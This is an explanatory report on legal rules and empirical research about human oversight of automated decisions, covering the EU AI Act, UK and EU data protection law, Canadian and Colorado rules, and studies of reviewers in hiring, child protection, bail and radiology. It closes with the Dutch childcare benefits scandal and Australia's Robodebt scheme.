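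The Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. The deployer must tell people if the system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

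Article 26 lets the deployer organise its own resources and sets no maximum caseload. A provider could supply a good override button to an office that gives its staff 30 seconds per file, and whether the office had given them enough "support" could be disputed. The EDPS checklist is more specific about workload, but it is only for self-assessment.

Article 27 requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. Companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must do the same. The assessment covers who is likely to be affected, what harm they face, how human oversight will work and what the deployer will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer must send the results to the national regulator but does not need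 its approval. Residents get no vote on the deployment, although a council or journalist who obtained the assessment could learn a good deal from it.

The Act sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Two people who each catch half of the false matches would together catch three-quarters, but only if their errors are independent. Colleagues who look at the same blurred image next to the same suggested name will tend to make the same mistakes.

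The two-person rule has a wide exception. It does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these fields, a false match can lead to arrest or deportation. Legislators had a reason for the exception, since finding a second trained officer may take too long in an emergency, but it is not limited to emergencies.

### Duties that start in 2027, or 2030

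None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. It changed Article 27 slightly to let deployers reuse parts of the impact assessment they already make under data protection law, and it requires the Commission's AI Office to develop a template questionnaire.

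The Act applies to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. According to the preamble, the date that counts is when the first unit of a given type and model went on the market. A company that sells one copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027 can go on selling that tool for years without meeting Article 14, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This gives providers a reason not to improve oversight features in old products if the improvement would count as a significant change. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

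The amendments also weakened a duty that already applied. Since February 2025, providers and deployers had had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support its development, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Once Article 26 applies, deployers of high-risk systems will still have to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training.

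### The UK changes the default

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. The EU prohibits significant automated decisions unless an exception applies, whereas the UK now permits them if the organisation provides safeguards, with tighter restrictions for decisions that use sensitive data. The safeguards are information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result.

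The new law also treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a token review is not enough. Anyone judging whether the involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. UK courts do not have to follow the SCHUFA judgment, which came after Brexit.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, proposed a test for meaningful involvement in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making), the reviewer should:

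- assess the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

A person must review the decision before the organisation applies it to the individual. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement. The ICO gives the example of a clocking-in system that flags a worker for repeated lateness. There is meaningful involvement if an HR manager reviews the data and then decides to issue a warning.

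Reviewers must also meet the criteria for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. If an organisation sends reviewers only the doubtful cases, which is a sensible use of their time, all its other decisions would be solely automated on the ICO's reading. In the UK it could usually still work this way if it provided the safeguards, but in the EU it would need one of the three exceptions. The EU's stricter default may push organisations there to review every decision superficially.

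The ICO also distinguishes making a decision from applying a rule that a human has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A benefits system that applied a fixed income limit might count as applying a rule, even though Robodebt showed how much harm a crude rule can do. The distinction is not sharp, since the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) also warns that even a simple system can fall within the provisions.

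The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) presents this guidance as a consultation draft that will inform a statutory code of practice. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still lists the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The statute binds organisations in the meantime, and the draft is the best evidence of how the regulator will interpret the statute. In practice, a draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) refers to evidence of inconsistent human involvement, and Inside Privacy reports a similar finding about recruiters who described their tools as mere support.

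### The Dutch, Canadian and American approaches

In March 2025, the Dutch Data Protection Authority, which fined Uber, consulted on draft guidance about meaningful human intervention. The draft interprets Article 22 of the GDPR and does not create a new rule. It groups the relevant factors under people, technology and design, process, and governance. Much of it concerns reviewers' working conditions, and the authority warned that time pressure, lack of knowledge or an unclear interface can affect the outcome. The ICO's five criteria mostly describe the reviewer's powers, knowledge and task, so a well-trained official with full authority might appear to meet most of them even with 200 files to clear by the evening. The Dutch approach would lead an inspector to ask about that workload.

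Canada's federal government requires more human involvement when an automated system's effects are more serious. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. A department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. Effects at Level I are slight, brief and easy to reverse, while those at Level IV are very serious and irreversible. At Levels I and II, a department may let the system decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, the process must include points where people can intervene, and a human must make the final decision.

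This focuses officials' time on the cases where an error would do the most harm. It also relies heavily on the questionnaire, which the department fills in about its own project. The directive binds federal departments, not provinces, cities or private companies.

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, and states have begun to write their own rules. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The 2024 law would have let people appeal adverse decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, with human review where technically feasible. The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, drops many of the earlier law's risk-management requirements and relies more on notice and on rights people can use after a decision. If an automated tool materially influenced an adverse decision, the person can ask to correct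 wrong data and to have a human meaningfully review the outcome, to the extent commercially reasonable.

The replacement is due to apply from 1 January 2027, although attempts to displace state AI laws could still affect it. Its limit on review is significant because human review costs the most where a company makes huge numbers of cheap decisions, so the companies that automate most heavily may have the best argument that review is commercially unreasonable. California's privacy regulator has also finalised rules on automated decisions, which Rijo says start on 1 January 2027 too.

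### One refusal under five sets of rules

Suppose a public office uses a trained model to assess claims for help with rent. The model profiles a claimant and recommends refusal. An official opens the file, spends a minute on it and signs. The rules differ on how much it matters what the official did in that minute.

| Rules | The official only signs | The official genuinely reviews the claim | Position in December 2026 |
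|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, including the Netherlands | Prohibited, unless a law authorises it with safeguards or another exception applies | Article 22 does not apply | In force |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties apply | The same duties apply | From 2 December 2027, or by 2 August 2030 for older public-sector systems |
| UK GDPR | Permitted with safeguards | Those safeguards are not required | In force, with guidance still in draft |
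| Canadian directive | Acceptable at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at III and IV | Acceptable at every level | In force for federal departments |
| Colorado's 2026 law | The claimant can ask for human review afterwards, within limits | The same | Due on 1 January 2027 |

In the EU and the UK, the claimant's legal position depends on whether the one-minute review was a real one. If it was a formality, the EU office can lawfully refuse the claim only if a law authorises automated refusals. A UK office could lawfully issue the same refusal if it told the claimant about the decision and offered a way to contest it. The rules differ less if the claim is for a disability benefit, because the model would then use health data, and both systems require special grounds for that. If the review was real, the claimant loses the specific rights that come with automated decisions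 but can still use the ordinary appeals against benefit refusals.

The SCHUFA ruling might apply if a separate company had produced the recommendation and the office nearly always followed it. The company's calculation could then count as the automated decision, regardless of what the official did. It is less clear that the reasoning extends to an office that runs its own model, because the court was concerned about a gap in legal protection when three parties are involved. An office that both calculates and decides can be required to explain its decision.

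In Canada, the result depends on how the department rates the harm. Lost rent money looks reversible if the office can pay the arrears a month later, which suggests Level II. An eviction during that month is much harder to undo, which points to Level III. Level III requires a human to make the decision. The official's signature meets that requirement at least formally, so the dispute is again about what the official did with the file.

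Colorado's approach avoids that dispute because the claimant's right depends on the tool's influence, not on the quality of the first review. But the claimant has to ask for a second review and go without the money while waiting. It is also unclear how a test of commercial reasonableness would apply to a public office, or whether the law covers public offices at all.

A claimant who wants to show that an official's review was a formality will rarely have seen the review. The GDPR makes the organisation responsible for demonstrating that it complied, and the ICO wants the organisation to keep a record of how the human was involved. A log might show that the official had the file open for 60 seconds and agreed with the model, and that officials in that office agree with it 98 percent of the time. Those figures suggest a cursory review, but careful officials dealing with simple claims could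 produce them too.

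## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Researchers need to know which of the machine's outputs were wrong, or what later happened to the people affected, to tell careful reviewers from careless ones. Few studies have either kind of information, and those that do disagree about how well reviewers perform.

### Fair and unfair advice in hiring and lending

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest experiments, run by the European Commission's research service. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose between two applicants twelve times. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had spent five minutes adding up numbers and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The HR staff earned more if the person they "hired" had completed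 more sums, and the bankers earned more if their borrower had repaid more.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. The others saw grades from a model trained on the applicants' results. One version used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The other version, which the researchers call fair, left both out. The researchers told participants which version they had, and warned users of the first that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

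Participants followed the discriminatory version as readily as the fair one, and afterwards they rated the two as equally fair. They overrode bad advice no more often than good advice, so their overrides did not filter out the bad advice.

Official summaries give conflicting impressions of how much AI advice participants followed. The EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission unit behind the study, reported that they "largely ignored AI advice". A year later, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow either version, but gave no rate. Both descriptions fit the results, because participants gave the two versions equally little weight. According to the final report, even when the model rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the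 time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

That small weight still changed whom participants chose. Participants without AI slightly favoured women. The fair version removed this tendency, while the discriminatory version turned it into a bias against women, mainly among male participants. The discriminatory version also led participants to choose fewer Italians. German participants were still biased against Italians when they used the fair version. A biased tool can therefore shift outcomes even if its users reject its advice nearly half the time, because it pushes every choice in the same direction.

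It is not reassuring that participants ignored the advice, because their unaided choices were no better than random. Bankers deciding alone chose borrowers who returned 109 points on a loan of 100. The applicants whom the discriminatory model recommended returned 120, but bankers who saw its recommendations got back only 110. For the fair model, the figures were 115 and 107. The pattern in hiring was similar. These results may overstate the models' advantage, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate group of applicants.

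*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the experiment, describes this behaviour as algorithm aversion. This tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement is the opposite of automation bias.

Reviewers in the experiment saw only the six facts given to the discriminatory model: gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score. The score came from a questionnaire about motivation and confidence, and there was no interview to read. A real recruiter has a CV and can ring a referee. The participants also earned only about €4 to €6 on average, and nobody lost a job or a home because of their choices. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them said they would generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer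 guidance on when to override.

### Child-protection teams in Colorado

Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills report a more encouraging result in *Better Together?*. Their randomised trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 in a large Colorado county and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 referrals. Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which families to investigate. For a random selection of households, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20, much like Allegheny's, that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. Using the score was optional, but according to their notes, the teams consulted it in at least 73 percent of decisions when it was available.

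The researchers then examined hospital records across the state. Children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer injury admissions, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7 percent of the time, which narrowly misses the usual 5 percent standard. The group with scores also had lower rates of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment. An index combining all six was 0.05 standard deviations lower in that group, a difference that narrowly met the 5 percent standard. For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than those who did not. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures in advance but had not specified how to combine them.

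The teams did not achieve this by following the score, since they investigated high-scoring children no more often when they could see it. They investigated about 30 percent of referrals with or without the score, but they chose different families. Investigators found injuries in about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had access to the score, compared with 6 percent when it did not. The children whom teams with the score decided not to investigate also later had fewer of the worrying hospital visits.

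The model mostly summarised a family's history with child protection services, which staff could already look up, and it had no information about the new allegation. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped even teams that did not follow it because the summary saved them effort searching old files, so they could think harder about what had changed. The notes offer some support for this. Teams with the score were about 4 percentage points more likely to use words about time, such as "new" or "prior", and about 4 points more likely to mention siblings or custody. The benefits also came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. But the researchers could not rule out that seeing any number simply reminded people to consider the family's history.

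The trial compared teams with the score to teams without it. No group used the score alone to make decisions, because state law requires investigation of some allegations regardless of the family's history. The claim that people with the tool do better than the tool alone is therefore based on an estimate.

To make the comparison, the researchers took the children whose teams had no score and imagined an algorithm that investigated the 30 percent with the highest predicted risk. Where this matched the team's real decision, they used the child's real hospital record. They assumed that children investigated only by the team would have been no worse off without an investigation, which favours the algorithm. For children investigated only by the algorithm, they tried a range of values for how much an investigation helps. At realistic values, the real teams with the score did better than the imagined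 algorithm, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

A related estimate bears on Allegheny's "mandatory" flag. Among top-scoring children whom teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score, but only 0.1 above when they could. Forcing teams that could see the score to investigate every top-scoring child would therefore have added little.

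The results on race are less certain. Only 170 of the children were Black. Without the score, teams investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children, and with it the rates were similar. Some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, so a few families could change the result. The trial also suggested smaller gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income, but none of those reductions was statistically distinguishable from zero.

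### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The Colorado trial measured whether decisions improved overall, but it could not show whether staff noticed when a particular score was wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County created a chance to study this. After the county launched its tool in 2016, the fault gave the model some incorrect inputs, often zeros where the records showed a history, so call screeners saw some scores that were too low and others that were too high. The county disclosed the fault.

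In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova recalculated what the scores should have been and compared the corrected scores with what staff did up to December 2017. They left out calls that the law required staff to investigate.

Screeners were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest. They were about equally likely to investigate families who should have had the "mandatory" flag whatever score appeared on the screen, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Investigators' later decisions suggest that the screeners had good reasons. In the same band of displayed scores, more than half of the investigated families with an underestimated score later received services,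 compared with 15 percent of the other investigated families.

Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. They overrode 43 percent of the mistaken "mandatory" flags, modestly more than the 34 percent they overrode among all such flags. At lower scores, an overestimate made no clear difference to their decisions. Overestimates can send an investigator to a family that did not need one.

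After the tool arrived, the share of families staff investigated among those who qualified for the flag rose from 58 percent to 71 percent. Staff were therefore using the score rather than ignoring it, and they still departed from it when it was badly wrong.

The researchers suggest two reasons. Screeners could open the underlying records, which were correct even when the model's inputs were not, and they had learned to do the job before the tool existed. The researchers tested neither explanation, and nobody knows whether staff hired after the launch would do as well. If Bainbridge was right about lost practice, they may not. Most of the errors were also mild, and "correct" meant only that a score was the one the model should have displayed, not that it was accurate about the child.

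### Judges and risk scores

American judges have used risk tools for decades in deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Kentucky has had one since 1976. The version that began in March 2011 added points for factors such as another pending case (7 points) and earlier misdemeanour convictions (2 points). A total of up to 13 counted as low or moderate risk. Judges saw the risk level but not the exact score.

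In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money for bail. In the months before, 90 percent of cases had fallen into these two groups, but judges had granted such release in only 32 percent of them, according to Camner McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*

Because the law left the method of predicting risk unchanged, researchers could separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases just below the high-risk threshold, where the recommendation applied, with those just above it. The recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in these marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation to release shifts some of the blame for a mistake away from the judge. Everyone can see the mistake when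 a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can see it when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well. The data fit this explanation better than the idea that judges had learned something new about risk, although Albright did not measure blame directly.

The wider effect of the law did not last, and more than half of it had disappeared by early 2016. Megan Stevenson, a law professor who studied the law, told The Intercept (2020) that judges were "going back to their prior ways". The American Constitution Society (2018) reported similarly disappointing results in Kentucky and Virginia, where tools recommended less incarceration for many defendants but barely changed judges' decisions. It also found that individual judges varied hugely in how closely they followed the advice.

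In slides on the Kentucky research, Albright reports that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same predicted risk. Part of the overall racial gap came from geography, because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely. These comparisons show that the power to override can widen a racial gap, although they cannot show what a judge knew about each defendant. The Allegheny researchers, by contrast, found no significant change in racial disparities after the county introduced its tool.

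The only randomised field trial with judges, in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine factors to predict whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. According to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), the choice at the hearing was between cash bail and release on a signature. An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found little overall effect, but suggested that the assessment may have made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men deemed risky.

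Later results did not support those hints. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that across 1,891 cases the assessment made no significant difference to the rate of wrong decisions in either direction, for men, women or any racial group. Decisions matched the assessment's recommendation 70 percent of the time.

This does not necessarily mean that human review failed. The assessment's recommendations were worse than unaided judgement, mainly because they called for cash bail for too many people who would not have reoffended. Following them more often would probably have led to more mistakes. The trial also evaluated only one judge, as Grimon and Mills point out, so it provides little evidence about judges in general.

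Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Their review was not systematic, and most of the studies it covers are American. One meta-analysis they include pooled 22 observational studies and found small reductions in incarceration, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. They see little sign that judges defer too much to the tools, and in Virginia the influence of the tools' recommendations declined over time.

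Some judges override the algorithm well. The review describes work by Angelova and colleagues on 62 bail judges, a minority of whom outperformed the algorithm. Both these judges and the weaker ones used facts that the algorithm lacked, but only the better judges chose useful ones. They were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had other aggravating features. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict misconduct before trial.

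### When professionals defer too much

Recruiters and judges often gave advice too little weight, but radiologists have given it too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

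Radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly about 20 percent of the time and the most experienced about 45 percent. All of them were qualified to read the scan and could see it. Wrong suggestions were far more common in this test than they would be in a product fit for use.

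Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as the radiologists did. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. The Allegheny screeners avoided many errors of omission when they investigated families with misleadingly low scores.

Whether people defer to a machine or resist it may depend partly on the task. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reviews studies that mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, such as in cockpits and clinics, where a correct answer already exists. The studies it reviews mostly found algorithm aversion in forecasting, where even an excellent model is often wrong and people lose trust in it after seeing it fail. This pattern is only suggestive, because different researchers studied different tasks and few compared the two directly.

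Wilson and colleagues cite the broadest evidence from before the newest field studies, a survey of experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, with gains mainly where people alone outperformed the AI. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and most put people in artificial settings. The Colorado trial adds evidence from a real workplace, where people had an advantage over the tool because only they knew about the new allegation, and they knew that the tool did not.

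The recent trials in hiring, child protection and the courts all tested grades or risk scores. None tested people reviewing a language model's written recommendation, which already includes reasons. The Allegheny researchers thought that explanations might have helped screeners discover the fault by showing them the model's inputs, or might have discouraged them from opening the records by giving them a neat summary. The second possibility seems more worrying with a language model, because its summary can read like a colleague's finished work, but these trials did not measure that effect.

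### Why the results differ

The best-supported explanation is private information, meaning relevant facts the reviewer has and the machine lacks. The Colorado teams had the new allegation, and the Allegheny screeners had the call and the correct records. The recruiters and bankers had only the facts given to the model, and the radiologists saw the same scan the AI had supposedly read.

Research on college advising provides a more direct measurement. Georgia State University took part in a trial in which specially trained advisers received automated alerts about students at risk and met those students regularly. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, analysed records of 5,269 meetings. They tested whether an adviser's choice of action was related to a student's later grades or continued enrolment, after accounting for everything an algorithm could have known.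 If it was not, the adviser had probably added nothing. They estimate that two out of three actions passed this test. Advisers' comments show that they drew on factors such as students' money troubles, career plans and family circumstances.

Passing the test is necessary for expertise but does not prove it. For example, an adviser might recommend tutoring to students who were already visibly struggling, and the advice would then be related to poor grades whether or not it helped. Students in the programme graduated at a rate 7 percentage points higher, but they also received more intensive advising, so the gain cannot be credited to the advisers' judgement alone. Of the eleven institutions in the trial, only Georgia State showed significant benefits.

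Researchers have measured the use of private information, but none of these studies randomly chose which reviewers received extra facts. Having the facts is also not enough, as the weaker bail judges showed.

Case volume is a plausible explanation, but there is less evidence for it. Laboratory studies suggest that people rely more on a machine when they are short of time or the task is complex. In Colorado, the score helped most in cases that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes, but those were also the hardest cases, and the score did not make discussions longer. None of the field studies randomly gave some reviewers more cases than others, so it is still conjecture that caseworkers in these workplaces would catch more mistakes with 15 minutes per case than with 30 seconds.

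Group discussion might also help. The Colorado teams had to reach a unanimous decision, so a member who doubted the score could make the others reconsider. Larger teams showed bigger improvements in some measures of fairness, but the county did not assign team sizes at random, and the trial did not compare teams with individuals working alone. Discussion among a whole team is not essential, because in Allegheny a screener and a supervisor caught many low scores between them.

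The Kentucky comparison shows that a recommendation can change decisions even when the prediction behind it stays the same, though the role of blame is an inference. In the Commission's experiment, participants were paid for accuracy and could have earned more by following the advice, but they mostly did not follow it. Laboratory work suggests that people defer less to a machine when they must account for their decisions. In Kentucky, though, fear of blame seems to have made judges too harsh before the recommendation was introduced. Accountability can encourage a reviewer to check the case, or to choose the mistake least likely to be noticed.

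Feedback could help reviewers learn when to trust themselves. People predicted reoffending much more accurately in laboratory studies where they learned immediately whether each answer was right than in studies without such feedback. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi attribute the good results to unrealistic conditions. Those participants also predicted without AI, so the studies do not show that feedback helps people decide when to override it. The professionals in the Commission's experiment complained that they never learned how their choices had turned out.

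Workplace reviewers, like judges who set bail, often get one-sided feedback. A bank sees which borrowers default but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. A reviewer who learns only from visible failures tends to become stricter, whether or not the machine was right.

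## What can organisations do when a single reviewer is not enough?

Staff in Colorado and Allegheny County improved on a risk score because they knew things the model did not. Most rules on automated decisions call for a human reviewer, whether or not that person knows anything the model does not. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argues that these rules do harm and that agencies should show that a system and its reviewers work before they use it.

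### Green's argument and his alternative

Green surveyed 41 policy documents, more than half of them laws or bills. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

His first premise is that people mostly cannot do what these policies require of them. Restricting solely automated decisions changes little in courts and welfare offices, where a person usually signs off on decisions already. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Meaningful involvement requires reviewers to understand the algorithm without relying on it, but explanations can mislead them, and automation bias persists even after training.

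The second premise is that a reviewer who misses errors still makes a system look safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges sentencing defendants consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts re-arrest, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence of one defendant, Loomis, because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score cannot improve sentencing unless it changes some sentences. If the court distrusted the scores, he argues, it should have kept them away from judges.

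Third, the requirement shifts blame from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it. Green draws on Madeleine Clare Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human can take the blame, which protects the technology and its makers, even if that person had little control over the system.

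Green's example is the first known wrongful arrest in the United States to result from facial recognition. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a clearly incorrect match. The companies behind the software blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detective deserved some blame for relying on the match, but disciplining him did not address the decision to give detectives such a tool.

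Green proposes a two-stage alternative that starts with the agency writing a report to justify the system. Some uses, among which Green includes police facial recognition, would be prohibited however accurate the software. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A well-tested algorithm could make decisions that need little discretion. People alone would decide when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable. In cases between these two, people would decide alone unless research showed that the algorithm helped them. The agency would have to test people and the algorithm together, first in a laboratory with members of the public and then with practitioners, and keep monitoring them after launch.

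In the second stage, the public or an elected body would have to approve the report before the agency could use the system. Green's model for cities is a surveillance ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which the council votes after a public meeting. State and federal agencies could publish a proposal, take comments and respond to them, as US agencies already do when they make regulations.

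One objection to Green's proposal is that some reviewers demonstrably help. Green acknowledged the Allegheny findings, and the Colorado trial came later. His proposal is compatible with both results because it doesn't assume that people can never oversee an algorithm. It puts the burden of proof on the agency, and the Colorado county could have met that burden with its trial results.

The Colorado trial shows a difficulty with testing before use. Its teams did well in real meetings about new allegations, but a laboratory exercise might have left out the information that made the teams useful. An elected body could address this by approving a limited trial first. Green's preference for people deciding alone also needs to be justified in each case, because the recruiters and bankers in the European Commission's experiment chose no better than chance without AI.

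### Employers who thought they had reviewers

Employers can sincerely believe that a person is making decisions that are in fact automated. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the UK regulator, the ICO, reports what it learned from employers that use automated recruitment tools. Most thought the tools only supported their decisions, but the evidence indicated that in practice the decisions were solely automated.

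Employers generally told hiring managers to look at the tools' suitability scores and select people for the next stage. But the ICO often saw signs that managers with a large pile of applications were unlikely to look at the low scorers' answers. In its case study, a tool marks applicants red, amber or green, and a manager is trained to review all of them. The manager reads the green applications, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager entered them.

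A manager who reads only the green applications may notice someone the tool has overrated but will miss anyone it has underrated. The ICO does not say how many employers it examined, so its finding cannot show how common the problem is. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 percent of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals reported automating rejections entirely.

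The ICO told employers to review every candidate properly or provide the safeguards for automated decisions. The employers had wrongly treated their instructions to managers as evidence of what managers did.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and told them to repay all the childcare benefit they had ever received, sometimes because of a tiny mistake. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) also reports that social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, though this figure does not show how many removals resulted from the debts.

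Software was only part of the cause. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and justice"), the Dutch House of Representatives' 2024 inquiry report, found that agencies had shared unsubstantiated risk scores and used methods that made some groups more likely to come under suspicion. The tax office gave about 11,000 people extra checks because they had dual nationality. But the inquiry attributed much of the harm to flawed laws that erased the difference between fraud and honest mistakes. Checking each risk score carefully would not have changed those laws.

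Managers at the tax office could have stopped the practice in 2017. That March, Sandra Palmen, a specialist adviser in its benefits division, wrote a memo saying that the office had unlawfully cut off the benefit of some 300 parents and that they should get compensation. According to Dutch News (2024), officials discussed the memo but took no action, and it became public only in 2020, after questions from MPs. One explanation, given in an annex in the Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's official publications, is that officials wanted to wait for the National Ombudsman's investigation and thought that this and a working group on compensation were an adequate response.

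How far up the warning went is disputed. Two top officials told a parliamentary committee under oath that they had not known of the memo. But NL Times' *Top officials lied in childcare allowance scandal investigation* (2021) reports that two Dutch news organisations reconstructed events and found that the memo had come up in crisis talks at the Finance Ministry. According to NL Times (2020), the committee also concluded that Eric Wiebes, then at that ministry, had known since August 2017 that parents had poor legal protection and were suffering disproportionately.

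The courts and parliament could have intervened too. The later inquiry found that administrative judges knew how devastating the results were and still failed to protect people. MPs had passed poor laws, failed to repair them and joined journalists in demanding tough action against fraud. The agencies also had a financial reason to carry on, because they had come to rely on recovered benefits to justify their budgets. The whole government resigned in January 2021. Three years later, the inquiry warned that the underlying patterns remained.

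### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was simpler, and its central mistake was arithmetical. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the system took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each one. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then claimed benefits in the second half and correctly reported no income, the system would still show earnings of A$1,000 in every fortnight. Anyone who could not disprove the inference got a demand for repayment.

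The Australian government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). Staff who checked the sums on each notice would have found no mistakes, because the error was in assuming steady earnings, when people on benefits often have casual or irregular work.

The first chance to stop the scheme came before it started. Human Services designed and ran it, and Social Services was responsible for the policy. In November 2014, lawyers advised Social Services that averaging did not accord with the legislation, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. Early in 2015 Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, told Social Services staff that the scheme would not use averaging. The anti-corruption commission found in 2026 that he had intentionally misled them. It also blamed the circumstances, including a rushed timetable, pressure from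 above and the compliance branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law.

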